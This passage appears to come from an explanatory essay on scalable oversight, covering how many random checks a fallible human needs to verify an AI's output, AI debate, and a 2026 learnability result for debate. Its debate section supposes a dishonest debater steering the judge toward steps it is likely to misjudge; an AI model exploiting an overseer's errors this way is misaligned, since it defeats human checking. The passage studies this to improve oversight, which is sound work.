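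The paper's main example is a conference schedule that an AI system says has no conflicts. The organizer checks randomly chosen requirements, such as whether a speaker's two sessions overlap, and rejects the schedule if any check fails. Suppose the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements. An organizer who never makes mistakes needs 299 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict, and one who gets 1% of checks wrong needs 302. But the chance of making no mistakes in 302 checks is only about 5% (0.99³⁰²), so the formula guarantees a correct schedule only a 5% chance of passing.

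With a list this short, the organizer should just check all 100 requirements once. On a longer list, rechecking every failure before rejecting the schedule would help. If slips are independent, a 1% slip rate then causes a false alarm on one check in 10,000, or about a 3% chance of any false alarm over 300 checks.

Several small checks can still be better than one large one. In another of the paper's examples, a person has to check the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. They can either multiply the matrices in full or do five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time. For the same total effort, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2% with the full multiplication and at most 3.3% with the five tests. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product falls only slightly, from 93.8% to 91.1%. These figures depend on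 assumptions about how reliable people are, and the paper's experiments used AI models in place of the human checker.

Debate needs fewer checks because Bob points to the problem, so the judge has fewer chances to make a mistake. But a dishonest Bob can choose the step that the judge is most likely to get wrong. Suppose Alice's argument is correct and 10,000 of its steps depend on human judgment. If people misjudge 1% of such steps, there are about 100 places where Bob could win unfairly, and he needs to find only one. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves open whether its results can hold when the judge is wrong about some questions.

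### Whether the debaters learn to be right

These proofs show that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not how many debates it takes to learn that strategy, which is what matters most for a training budget. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* by counting the wrong answers the debaters give while they learn. The debaters know a range of ways the judge might decide, but not which one the judge actually uses. After each debate they see the verdict but not the correct answer.

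Making the debaters compete can slow learning. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which two competing debaters can give wrong answers half the time, even though each follows a strategy that is optimal in the worst case. Two debaters who cooperate to learn how the judge decides give at most one wrong answer. The case is artificial, but it suggests that the best arrangement for checking an answer may not be the best for training.

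A judge's mistakes also do more damage during training than in a single debate. Suppose cooperating debaters would give at most D wrong answers while learning from a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues show that if the judge gets k debates wrong, the number of wrong answers may grow in proportion to D × k. In ordinary online learning, where the system sees a label after each answer, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus a smaller term.

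If D is 10 and a judge gets 1% of 10,000 debates wrong, D × k is 1,000, or a tenth of all the answers. Labelers in the Reddit summary project disagreed with each other 28% of the time. If a debate judge were wrong half that often, D × k would be 14,000. That is more than the number of debates, so the theory would no longer guarantee that the debaters learn anything.
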